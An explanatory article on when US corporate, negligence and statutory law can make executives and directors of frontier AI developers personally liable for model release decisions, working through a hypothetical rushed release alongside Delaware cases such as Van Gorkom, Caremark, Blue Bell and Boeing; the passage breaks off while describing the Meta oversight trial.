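# Personal liability of executives for AI safety and release decisions in US law

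## How a release decision can become an executive's own legal problem

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. For each new model, the company's leaders make a release decision, choosing whether to deploy it, delay it, restrict it to some users or withhold it. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model amid security concerns, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* When a released model causes harm, the people injured usually seek compensation from the company. The individuals who made the decision can also be liable under US law, though no single statute sets out when. Their liability can arise under company law (largely shaped by Delaware courts), negligence law, and statutes that regulators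 and prosecutors enforce.

A hypothetical case shows how these bodies of law apply to a single event. A frontier developer has published a safety framework that names a level of dangerous capability and promises extra safeguards for any model that reaches it. Tests show that a new model is near that level. The head of safety asks for two more weeks. The chief executive holds a 40-minute meeting and then releases the model on schedule.

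Frameworks of this sort are no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, as Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* explains. The invented case doesn't specify whether the board knew about the test results, whether the head of safety made the request by email or in person, or whether the model goes on to hurt anyone. Each of these facts affects who could sue the chief executive, and for what.

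### The company, its directors and its officers

A corporation is a separate legal person that owns its assets, owes its debts and is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Suppose a criminal uses the released model to shut down a hospital's computers. If the hospital sues for negligence, the obvious defendant is the developer, which has the money. OpenAI already faces lawsuits over harm from its products, including allegations of psychological manipulation and wrongful death, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). The developer's chief executive is liable only through her own conduct, not merely because she holds the office. If the hospital sues her along with the company, it must allege what she did.

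How the law treats an executive's decision depends partly on the role in which she made it. A director sits on the board. An officer is a senior executive who runs the company or part of it. In the usual chain of command, as Anthropic describes it in an account of its own governance, the board selects and oversees the leadership team, above all the chief executive, and the leadership team hires and manages everyone else. One person can hold both roles. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported, from Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering (IPO), that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, also sits on the board's nominations and governance committee.

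In the invented case, the chief executive released the model as an officer. If the other directors never heard about the test results, a plaintiff can't accuse them of weighing those results badly. The claim against them would be that they had no working system for learning of such results, which falls under the duty of oversight and requires proof of bad faith. Some developers have set up a way for such news to reach the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members at the time of the filing, and the company cites whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of a decision its board may weigh. At a company with such a committee, a plaintiff would want to know whether the head of safety's request ever reached it.

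### Duties to the company and duties to everyone else

Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties to the company, not to the public. These are legal duties to act carefully and loyally. Anthropic writes that in the standard corporate set-up, only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. This is also true of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. The board may consider the interests of a hospital affected by the company's decisions, but the hospital has no claim if the board fails to do so.

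The hospital would therefore have to rely on a duty that the chief executive owed it directly. This would usually be the duty of care in negligence law, which is to take reasonable care not to harm others. It is often confused with the "duty of care" in company law, which is a duty owed to the company to make decisions based on adequate information.

Regulators and prosecutors can also bring cases against an executive, but they need a statute that applies to individuals, such as one that forbids misleading investors about how thoroughly the company tested a model. The executive may face a civil penalty, a ban on serving as a director of a public company or, in a criminal case, prison.

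One release can lead to all of these at once. The hospital sues over its losses, a regulator investigates what the company told investors, and a shareholder complains that the chief executive exposed the company to both. The claims concern the same 40 minutes, but the plaintiffs have to prove different things about them.

### What an executive should do and when a court steps in

In corporate law, the standard of conduct describes how directors and officers should behave. When they are sued, judges apply a far more forgiving test, called the standard of review.

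Under the standard of conduct, the chief executive in the invented case should have asked what two more weeks of testing could reveal, how bad the worst plausible finding would be and what the delay would cost. A Delaware judge will not hold her liable just because she did this poorly. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that a decision was proper if the people who made it acted in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. To overcome that presumption for lack of care, a plaintiff must show gross negligence, meaning carelessness far beyond an ordinary mistake. Even then, the company's charter may rule out money damages.

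The gap is deliberate, because judges have no special skill in running companies and hear a case only after things have gone wrong, when the risk looks more obvious than it did at the time. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they generally want managers to take some risks that a cautious person with one job and one reputation would decline. It is much less clear that this reasoning suits a decision whose worst outcomes fall on strangers, because they never agreed to take the risk.

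In negligence law, by contrast, judge and jury apply the same standard that the defendant should have met, reasonable care, and following industry practice is not a complete defense. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Few tugs had one at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of one. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend a short test period simply by showing that its rivals' test periods are just as short. A 40-minute meeting might well satisfy a Delaware judge in a shareholder's case but still look careless to a jury in the hospital's case.

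### How a derivative suit works

Suppose the developer pays the hospital a large settlement. The company has lost money because of its chief executive's decision, and if she breached a fiduciary duty, the claim against her belongs to the company. The board ordinarily decides whether a company sues, so it would have to sue its own chief executive, perhaps over a decision it approved.

Company law deals with this awkward position through the derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. It usually runs as follows:

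1. The shareholder collects evidence. Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, shareholders may ask to inspect certain company documents before they sue.
2. The shareholder either asks the board to bring the claim or explains why asking would be pointless. Lawyers call the second course pleading demand futility. It takes specific facts to show that the board could not judge the matter impartially, typically because at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves or depend on someone who does.
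3. If the judge accepts this, the suit goes ahead and the parties exchange evidence. If not, the judge dismisses it and control of the claim stays with the board.
4. Any recovery goes to the company. The shareholder gains only through the value of the shares, and the lawyers normally take their fee out of what they obtained.

Many suits end at the second step, before any witness has testified. The chief executive in the invented case could therefore benefit from having kept the test results to herself. Her own conduct would look worse, but the other directors would look innocent and so better able to decide whether the company should sue her, and they might decide against it.

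The shareholder must also have owned shares when the disputed decision took place. Someone who bought shares in a developer this month cannot bring a derivative suit over a model it released last year. Delaware also requires plaintiffs who claim that a public benefit corporation's board neglected its balancing duty to hold 2 percent of the stock or $2 million worth of it, though CNA notes that investors can combine their holdings to reach that level.

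Investors who bought shares at a price inflated by a false statement sue for their own losses, so their suits are not derivative.

### Where the developers have their legal homes

A company's legal home determines which laws it has to follow (Duke, 2026, *ExxonMobil shareholders approve moving company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas*). The law of that state, rather than the state where the company is headquartered, governs what directors and officers owe to the company. Most of the largest US businesses have chosen Delaware for its specialist business court. Three frontier developers changed their legal position between October 2025 and November 2026.

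| Developer | Company at the top | Legal form | State of incorporation | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | Listed on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | Private |
| xAI | SpaceX | Corporation | Texas | Public since June 2026 |

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside counsel Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the Delaware public benefit form as Anthropic's first step in committing itself to safety. The company now has many more shareholders. It sold shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026), and trading began the next day, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). Anyone who buys shares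 may be able to bring a derivative suit over later releases.

OpenAI took its present form in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of it. Chief executive Sam Altman has ruled out taking the company public in 2026, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 (Isidore, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies*, 2026) and is incorporated in Texas, according to the cover page of its *Form S-1* (2026). Delaware precedents do not bind Texas courts, and shareholders of Texas companies may find it harder to sue. A 2025 Texas law lets companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake before suing, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Exxon wins shareholder backing for legal move to Texas*. SpaceX's listing terms direct shareholder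 disputes to the Texas Business Court and to arbitration, and they prohibit investor class actions. In Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, lawyers were certain that someone would challenge those terms in court.

Google and Meta build their models inside much larger listed companies that have several other businesses. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) reports that seven Chan Zuckerberg holding companies had about 56.1 percent of the votes in October 2026 and approved a new charter by written consent. Ordinary shareholders who object to a release decision at such a company cannot outvote the people who support it, so they can only sell their shares or sue.

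None of this affects the hospital, because people outside the company sue under ordinary tort law, usually that of the state where the harm occurred, regardless of where the developer is incorporated.

### The case for personal liability and its four premises

Supporters of personal liability expect it to make executives more careful about what they release. That expectation rests on four premises:

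1. A release decision can make an executive personally liable.
2. The loss would fall on the executive, not on the company or an insurer.
3. Liability depends on the quality of the decision, not only on its record.
4. Executives who face such exposure decide differently.

Any of these premises could fail while the others hold. For example, a court might find the chief executive liable, but an insurer might pay the whole sum, since companies commonly promise to cover their executives' legal costs and buy insurance for that purpose. The third premise is open to doubt because judges know a decision mainly through the release record, the documents that show what the decision-makers knew, considered and decided. Years later, an executive who thought hard but wrote nothing down may look worse than one who signed a careful memo without much thought.

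The fourth premise is about how executives behave, which statutes alone can't settle. It also complicates the other three, because people respond to the liability they believe they face. A chief executive who wrongly thinks she could lose her house may delay a release that would have carried little legal risk. One who has never heard of the duty of oversight will not change anything because of it. Even a fully insured defendant spends days answering a hostile lawyer's questions, with her private messages in evidence, and she may dread that more than the financial cost.

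Suppose that exposure does have some effect. In the invented case it could take one of three forms.

The threat of liability changes a decision when the chief executive does something with the model that she would not otherwise have done, such as granting the two weeks or releasing it on schedule to only a small group of customers.

A changed process alters how the company reaches its decision. For example, the head of safety might present the results to a board committee, or an outside evaluator might repeat the tests. The company may still release the model on the planned day, but the process has value if it would have caught a worse result.

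A changed record means only that a lawyer writes up the reasons after the same people hold the same 40-minute meeting and reach the same conclusion. The head of safety may also start making such requests by telephone to keep them out of the record.

From outside, the last two are hard to tell apart, since both produce more documents. Kierans and colleagues favor thorough documentation, citing research with judges, attorneys and insurers in the nuclear field which found that good governance records can significantly reduce a company's exposure to liability. They also describe Japan's nuclear sector before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal procedures were in place but people ignored safety problems they found uncomfortable. Together, these findings are a little worrying, because if good records lower exposure by themselves, an executive can get the protection without being cautious.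 To understand a developer's process, it is therefore more useful to know whether anyone who reviewed the release had the authority to grant the two weeks, and has ever used it, than to count meetings and memos.

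## Why a careless release decision is rarely a breach of duty to the company

A shareholder might sue to make the chief executive in the invented case repay what the company paid the hospital. The natural claim would be that she breached her duty of care under company law by deciding without adequate information. That duty concerns how she reached her decision, so proving that waiting would have been wiser is not enough.

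To be adequately informed, directors need to review only what is material to the decision, but they must read it critically, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a guide to the state's corporate law written by law firms and corporate service providers. Judges generally look at how much time the directors had, what they read, how hard they questioned it and whether they sought expert advice. In the invented case, test results close to a danger level the company had published are plainly material, and so is the head of safety's reason for wanting two more weeks. If the chief executive read the results and asked about that reason, 40 minutes may have been enough.

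A poorly informed decision is a breach only if it amounts to gross negligence, which the Delaware guide describes as a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful fiduciary. An executive who reads a long test report too quickly and misses a worrying figure has probably made an ordinary mistake, but one who never asks whether the tests are finished is much closer to gross negligence.

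### The conditions of the business judgment rule

To get past the business judgment rule, the plaintiff has to knock out one of the conditions on which its presumption rests.

A court will respect a business judgment only if someone made one. If a model went out because nobody at the company had looked at it, the claim falls under the duty of oversight instead. The chief executive did decide, so the shareholder cannot rely on this condition.

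She must have informed herself, which brings in the gross negligence standard.

She must also have acted in good faith, honestly believing, even if mistakenly, that the release was best for the company. For example, she might have thought that a rival's launch the following week would hurt the company more than a small chance of a worse test result. But under Delaware law, a director may not cause the company to break the law to make a profit, so a plan to ignore a safety statute and treat the fine as a business expense gets no protection.

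Finally, the decision-makers must have had no conflict of interest. When a board decides, the presumption normally holds as long as most of the directors have no conflict. If most of them do, they may have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the company, a far harder test. A chief executive who decides alone has no disinterested colleagues whose votes could save the decision. It is also less settled how fully the rule protects such an officer, since courts developed it for boards.

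### The Trans Union sale

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (Delaware Supreme Court, 1985) is the best-known case in which honest directors breached their duty by making a hurried decision. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reproduces the opinion.

Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a company that leased railcars. In September 1980, as he approached mandatory retirement at 65, he decided to explore a sale. He settled on a price of $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. He had the company's controller work out whether a buyer could pay off the debt needed for a purchase at that price, then took the figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed to the price and insisted that the board act within three days.

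Van Gorkom gave the directors a day's notice of a board meeting at noon on Saturday and told almost nobody its purpose. An hour beforehand he informed the senior managers, most of whom opposed the deal. He then spoke to the directors for 20 minutes. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was at the low end of the fair price range, and no director asked him why. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

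The trial judge ruled for the directors, but the Supreme Court reversed, with two of its five justices dissenting. The plaintiffs had not alleged fraud, bad faith or self-dealing, and the outside directors included four chief executives and a former business school dean. The majority still found gross negligence, because the directors had approved the sale of the company after two hours, with no prior notice, no emergency and no sound information about its value. The $17 premium over the market price did not excuse the decision, because the directors believed the market undervalued the shares, and neither did a lawyer's alleged warning that shareholders might sue if they refused the sale.

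Parts of the opinion fit a release decision fairly well. The court criticized the directors for not considering an adjournment or asking Pritzker for more time. In the invented case, the head of safety asked for more time, and the deadline was the company's own launch date, which the chief executive could have moved. The court also noted that the chief financial officer's study measured whether a buyer could carry the debt, not what Trans Union was worth. An executive could make a similar mistake by treating a test that shows a model fails certain hacking tasks as evidence that the model is safe to release.

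The court judged the directors on the information reasonably available on September 20, when they voted. Reassuring news that arrived later did not make their decision informed. The same principle helps the chief executive if she was well informed on release day and the model then caused harm that nobody had foreseen.

Many more decisions like this one are unlikely. Open Casebook says it is the only case in which Delaware courts imposed damages on disinterested directors for breach of the duty of care, and that a court today would probably not do so on the same facts.

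The closest later case concerned Disney, which hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and dismissed him 14 months later with severance worth about $130 million. Shareholders sued, lost after a 37-day trial and lost again in the Delaware Supreme Court in 2006. The board's compensation committee had considered Ovitz's terms at a one-hour meeting that also dealt with other business. The members did not have a draft of the contract, and their outside consultant did not attend. But they had a term sheet, and two of them had worked through the figures with the consultant the month before.

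A judge can therefore infer fairly little from the length of the meeting. The chief executive's 40 minutes would resemble Disney's hour if she had in front of her a written analysis that her staff had spent weeks preparing, and the Trans Union meeting if she had only a quick spoken account.

### How exculpation removes the damages

Premiums for directors' liability insurance rose sharply after *Van Gorkom*. In 1986 the Delaware legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of the corporation statute, which lets a company's charter include an exculpation clause freeing directors from money damages for breaching the duty of care. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, the clause cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of law or a transaction that brought the director an improper personal benefit. These clauses are now standard, so directors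 who are grossly negligent in approving a release will usually owe no damages.

For 36 years, the statute allowed this protection only for directors. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2009 that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors, so officers had the duties without the protection. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Authorizes 102(b)(7) Exculpation of Senior Officers* (2022), plaintiffs' lawyers used this gap in merger suits, where they could continue a case against the officers after a judge had dismissed similar claims against the directors.

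The legislature changed the rule on August 1, 2022, and a company may now exculpate certain officers too (Zeberkiewicz and Greco, 2022, *Amendments to the DGCL Permit Officer Exculpation*). Shareholders must approve the change to an existing charter, and the new clause does not cover earlier conduct.

The protection for officers is narrower, because it does not cover claims brought by the company or by a shareholder on its behalf. The losses from a bad release usually fall on the company first, as settlements, fines or canceled contracts, and a claim to recover them is a derivative claim, which the officer's clause does not cover. The clause helps mainly when shareholders sue for a loss of their own, for example because an officer's carelessness led them to accept too little for their shares in a merger.

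The table assumes that the charter contains the broadest clause the statute allows.

| Breach | Shareholders sue for their own loss | The company sues, or a shareholder sues on its behalf |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence by a director | No damages | No damages |
| Gross negligence by a covered officer | No damages | Damages possible |
| Disloyalty or bad faith by either | Damages possible | Damages possible |

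The chief executive therefore has a selfish reason to take the release to the board, because doing so would lower her exposure. If she is also a director and votes there, exculpation covers her vote but not what she did as an officer, including a careless briefing that left out the head of safety's request. Taking the decision to the board would also put the test results before people who might ask for the two weeks.

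Her risk as an officer is smaller in practice than it appears from the table, because the shareholder must still establish demand futility, meaning that it would be futile to ask the board to bring the claim. Directors who cannot owe damages for their own carelessness have little to fear from the case, so they will often keep control of it, and they may prefer not to sue their own chief executive. She has more reason to worry about being sued by a new board that takes over after her dismissal, or by a bankruptcy trustee.

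Exculpation protects an officer from paying damages, but the officer has still breached the duty. A judge can still issue an injunction, the National Law Review notes, though that is little help to a shareholder who learns of a release only once it is public. Outside advisers can remain liable for aiding an officer's breach even if the officer owes no damages, according to Mintz (2022). In principle, that could include a law firm or testing company that knowingly helped an executive carry out a reckless release.

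The clause also covers only some officers, such as the president, chief executive and chief financial officer. A head of safety may not qualify unless she is among the highly paid executives named in the company's securities filings or has agreed in writing to count as an officer for this purpose. At some companies, a head of safety who asked for more testing could therefore have less protection than a chief executive who refused it.

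### Relying on experts and colleagues

No director can personally check every test of a frontier model, but Section 141(e), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees or board committees. They may also rely on an outside expert who was chosen with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe are within the expert's competence.

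Section 141(e) covers members of the board and its committees, but not officers. If the chief executive tells the board that testing went well and the directors have no reason to doubt her, they can invoke the statute even if she was wrong. She can't invoke it for the decision she made as an officer. She can still argue that it was reasonable to trust a competent head of safety, but a judge would weigh that only as evidence of her care.

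Directors can lose the protection for relying on reports as well. The Trans Union directors claimed it and failed because Van Gorkom described an agreement he hadn't read and the financial study addressed a different question. The court required a report to be relevant to the decision and refused to protect blind reliance.

Relying on experts is somewhat harder for AI developers, whose experts work in a young field. A board could reasonably trust an outside evaluator on whether a model completed a set of laboratory tasks. It is harder to judge whether the same evaluator is competent to say that the model is safe for public release. Directors who treat a finding about the tasks as a finding that the model is safe to release may have no relevant report to rely on.

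### What a public benefit corporation adds and withholds

Directors at Anthropic and OpenAI have a balancing duty under section 365, in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. A director who votes to delay a model for the sake of outsiders can cite this statutory duty to consider them, even if shareholders lose money.

The same section that denies outsiders such as the hospital a claim also makes the balancing duty easy to satisfy. A director's decision passes if it is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A prompt release and a two-week delay could both pass on the same test results. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to strike a proper balance is not treated as having acted in bad faith or disloyally for purposes of exculpation.

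Under Section 367, shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests only if they own 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million in stock. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, a modest holding for an investment fund. OpenAI is private, so its investors need the full 2 percent, which few could reach alone. A shareholder who claims that directors were grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves would argue that the threshold does not apply.

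### OpenAI's terms on safety decisions

OpenAI accepted a stricter rule when it restructured in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which the state's attorney general agreed not to object. One of them requires directors of the public benefit corporation to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

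This replaces the statutory balance with a ban on considering profit. If the hypothetical chief executive's company had the same rule and she took the release to the board, the directors could not lawfully approve it to stop a rival from taking the company's customers. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI places the rule in the corporation's charter, which binds directors more firmly than a company policy would.

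But the mission is broader than safety; it is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could honestly believe that early access to a useful model serves that mission better than two more weeks of tests, and a court would find it hard to tell that belief from a commercial motive. The rule matters most when someone has written down the commercial motive. A director who knowingly voted for revenue over safety, in violation of the charter, would have trouble claiming good faith, and exculpation does not cover bad faith.

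OpenAI also agreed that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee may require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The California memorandum calls for a contract that effectively gives the committee the right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter at the time of the restructuring, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. In the invented case, such a committee could have granted the two weeks over the chief executive's objection.

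In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the company's original plan, called the rule for directors the most important improvement but still found the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His objection concerns whether the committee will use its powers, which the documents cannot show.

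The two attorneys general and the nonprofit are the main enforcers. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, and California can take disputes over its memorandum to a San Francisco court. Neither arrangement gives an injured hospital its own claim. The mission-only rule covers the board and the safety committee but does not mention officers who decide without them.

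### Texas and Nevada

The chief executive would be safer still if her company were a listed Texas corporation like SpaceX, which owns xAI. Under a 2025 Texas statute, a plaintiff who sues a director or officer of such a company over a business decision must prove both a breach of duty and that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Gross negligence alone is not enough, even if the company itself is suing.

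Nevada has a similar rule for both directors and officers. Unless the company's articles provide for greater liability, damages generally require intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. A Delaware company needs a charter clause to exculpate directors or officers, and even then it cannot exculpate an officer from a derivative claim, so an executive's exposure for honest carelessness is greatest in Delaware.

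### Three changes to the invented case

Suppose first that the chief executive knew the test results existed and released the model without reading them. These facts give the shareholder the strongest claim for breach of the duty of care, because the results were material and available, and she could have read them quickly. A good oral summary from the head of safety might be an adequate defense. Without one, a Delaware judge could find gross negligence, and the officer's exculpation clause would not protect her because the claim belongs to the company. If she avoided the results because she feared what they would show, the plaintiff would also allege bad faith.

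Now suppose she read everything, asked what two more weeks might reveal, heard that a worse result was possible but unlikely, and released the model anyway. The shareholder will almost certainly lose, even if the head of safety turns out to have been right, because the decision was informed and the judge will not weigh the risk again. The exception would be a release that she knew was illegal, for instance because a statute required safeguards that she left out. The careful reading that protects her from shareholders can count against her if the hospital sues for negligence, because it proves that she knew about the danger.

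In the last change, the chief executive has arranged to sell $30 million of her shares the week after the launch, and a delay would probably lower the price. Owning shares is not normally a conflict, and under section 365 the same is true for public benefit corporations. But the timing of this sale gives her a reason to prefer the planned launch date, which shareholders who are keeping their shares don't have. If the plaintiff can show that the sum was large enough to sway her, the claim becomes one of disloyalty. She would lose the presumption in her favor, might have to prove that the decision was fair to the company, and could not rely on exculpation as either a director or an officer.

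She could reduce that risk by telling the board about the sale and leaving the release decision to directors who are not selling shares. At a private developer that arranges a single share sale for its insiders, most of the board might be selling too, and the decision would then have to go to the remaining directors.

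## The board's duty of oversight: reporting systems, red flags and bad faith

If the company in the invented case pays the hospital a large settlement, a shareholder who wants the other directors to cover it would have to claim that they breached the duty of oversight. Lawyers often call this the Caremark duty, after the 1996 case in which a Delaware judge set it out.

Exculpation does not cover bad faith, so the directors could owe damages, and that possibility also makes demand futility easier to plead. But bad faith is much harder for the shareholder to prove than carelessness.

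Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls," or if they had such a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations." Judges still use this wording. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn did so in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), when she dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors. A shareholder can therefore bring a no-system claim based on the first failure or a red-flags claim based on the second. A red-flags claim usually rests on a warning that the directors saw and ignored.

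### How bad faith became the test

Until 1996, Delaware directors could generally trust their employees unless they had reason to be suspicious. That changed with a suit against the directors of Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over allegations that it illegally paid doctors for referring patients. In a settlement, the company promised modest improvements in how its board supervised compliance, and the directors paid nothing. Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement because he thought the shareholders would probably lose at trial. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate reporting system, but that a claim for failing to do so was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

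The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the *Caremark* test for director oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions by people running an investment fraud. The court upheld the dismissal of the case against the bank's directors, who had a compliance program and received reports on it. The program's failure did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith. The court held that directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job, and it therefore treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty.

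The bad-faith requirement makes obvious sense for a red-flags claim, since ignoring a warning is a choice. The reason for it is less obvious when a reporting system is missing, because the board might never have thought of setting one up. Judges therefore look for any genuine attempt to create one. Even a poor system suggests that the directors tried. If they made no attempt at all on a matter central to the company, a judge can infer that they knew they were neglecting it. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) also treats bad faith as the standard for every type of oversight claim.

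Oversight liability requires bad faith, so gross negligence is not enough, even after a disaster. A director who skims a safety report and misses the page showing that a model is near a dangerous level is careless, perhaps grossly so. But a director who reads the page, understands it and asks the staff to stop sending such reports is acting in bad faith.

### What counts as a reporting system

Claims that a board had no oversight system became more realistic after a June 2019 decision involving the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. A listeria outbreak linked to the company had killed three people in 2015. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived his suit, holding that his complaint supported an inference that the board had failed to set up any system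 for monitoring food safety (Pusey, 2019, *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived*).

Blue Bell had managers responsible for food safety, and government inspectors visited its plants, but the court held that neither was a substitute for board oversight. Because Blue Bell made only ice cream, contamination threatened the whole business. Courts call this kind of danger a mission-critical risk, and they expect the board itself to try to monitor it.

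Boeing's directors faced both types of claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Meson, a corporate lawyer writing on The D&O Diary, notes that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash. Zurn let the suit proceed in 2021. The parties settled for $237.5 million, payable to the company, and governance changes. The court approved the settlement in March 2022.

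A committee that does little actual oversight may not satisfy the board's duty. Stanford Law School cites *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), in which the audit committee of an electric vehicle parts maker did not act on years of warnings from the company's auditors about dealings with insiders. The judge did not accept the outward signs of oversight as a defense.

A 2025 ruling about Teligent, a drug maker, is a closer parallel to the chief executive who keeps test results to herself. Teligent's directors argued that management had told them about compliance matters from time to time. According to Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al*, the court found this inadequate because it let management choose whether to report on central compliance risks. The board also had no committee responsible for those risks. According to Bonadurer (2026), in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark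 Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, the judge allowed the no-system claim to proceed but dismissed the red-flags claim. Plaintiffs will find it hard to win both claims on the same facts, because directors who received no reports of a problem can't be shown to have ignored them.

At a frontier developer, the equivalent of the missing rule would require staff to send the board certain test results, whether or not the chief executive thinks they are worth the board's time. A small committee that receives the results, meets before major releases and asks questions would probably be enough to defeat a claim that the board had no reporting system, even if the committee missed something important.

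### When a report becomes a red flag

Clovis Oncology was a small drug company whose prospects rested on one lung cancer treatment. The rules of its clinical trial allowed it to count only confirmed improvements in patients. Shareholders alleged that management also reported unconfirmed ones, which made the drug look more effective, and that the directors could see this in the reports they received. In October 2019, the Court of Chancery allowed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags to proceed. An AI developer's directors could face a similar claim if a law required a safety test and they knew that managers were leaving out the worst runs.

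Many warnings are less clear. Zurn's second Boeing ruling, issued on August 13, 2026, shows how much bad news a board can receive without facing a substantial likelihood of liability. In January 2024, a door plug flew off a 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and had not put them back. The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with reports that Boeing's directors had received over three years, and argued that nearly all were red flags.

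Zurn dismissed the suit. After the crashes, Boeing set up a board committee on aerospace safety, which met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Zurn worried that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. In her view, a red flag has to show that the company is breaking the law or heading for a serious corporate trauma, and the need to act must be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.

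Many of the reports failed that test because they concerned ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce. Others were too vague. The board knew that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent the company formal notices, but the shareholders did not show that the board knew what the relevant notices were about. Some reports, including those about debris left in aircraft, had no connection to the missing bolts.

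The most difficult example for Boeing was that workers had certified steps they had not completed properly. Management told the board that the problem had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023 and that its efforts to fix it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn still found no red flag, because the same reports described new training, new tools and a search for the causes. The ruling sets a very high bar for liability, since a board can know that a safety problem has persisted for two years and not be liable so long as management is visibly working on it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* interprets the ruling the same way.

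But taking some action is not always a defense. *Brewer v. Turner* (2025) concerned a bank whose former deputy general counsel wrote to the board that its overdraft fees were illegal. He alleged that the bank had looked for ways to replace the revenue instead of stopping the practice. The board took steps to look into the letter, but the Court of Chancery found that the facts alleged could amount to bad faith, according to the National Law Review. The directors then sought an early appeal, arguing that the ruling conflicted with other decisions. The trial judge disagreed, according to a Delaware Supreme Court order.

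The two cases seem consistent. Boeing's directors read general reports about problems that managers were trying to fix. The bank's directors received a specific accusation of illegality from someone qualified to make it, and the alleged reason for delay was money. The head of safety's request for two more weeks falls between them. It is specific and comes from someone qualified to make it, but a model close to a danger level is not necessarily illegal.

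### Two trials and a settlement

For almost 30 years, no oversight claim against the directors of a public company went to trial in Delaware. One against Meta's directors did on July 16, 2025. It arose from the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Shareholders alleged that Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders had ignored red flags about privacy, then used the company's money to pay a $5 billion fine that shielded them from consequences. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) valued the claims at $7 billion; other accounts put them at $8 billion.

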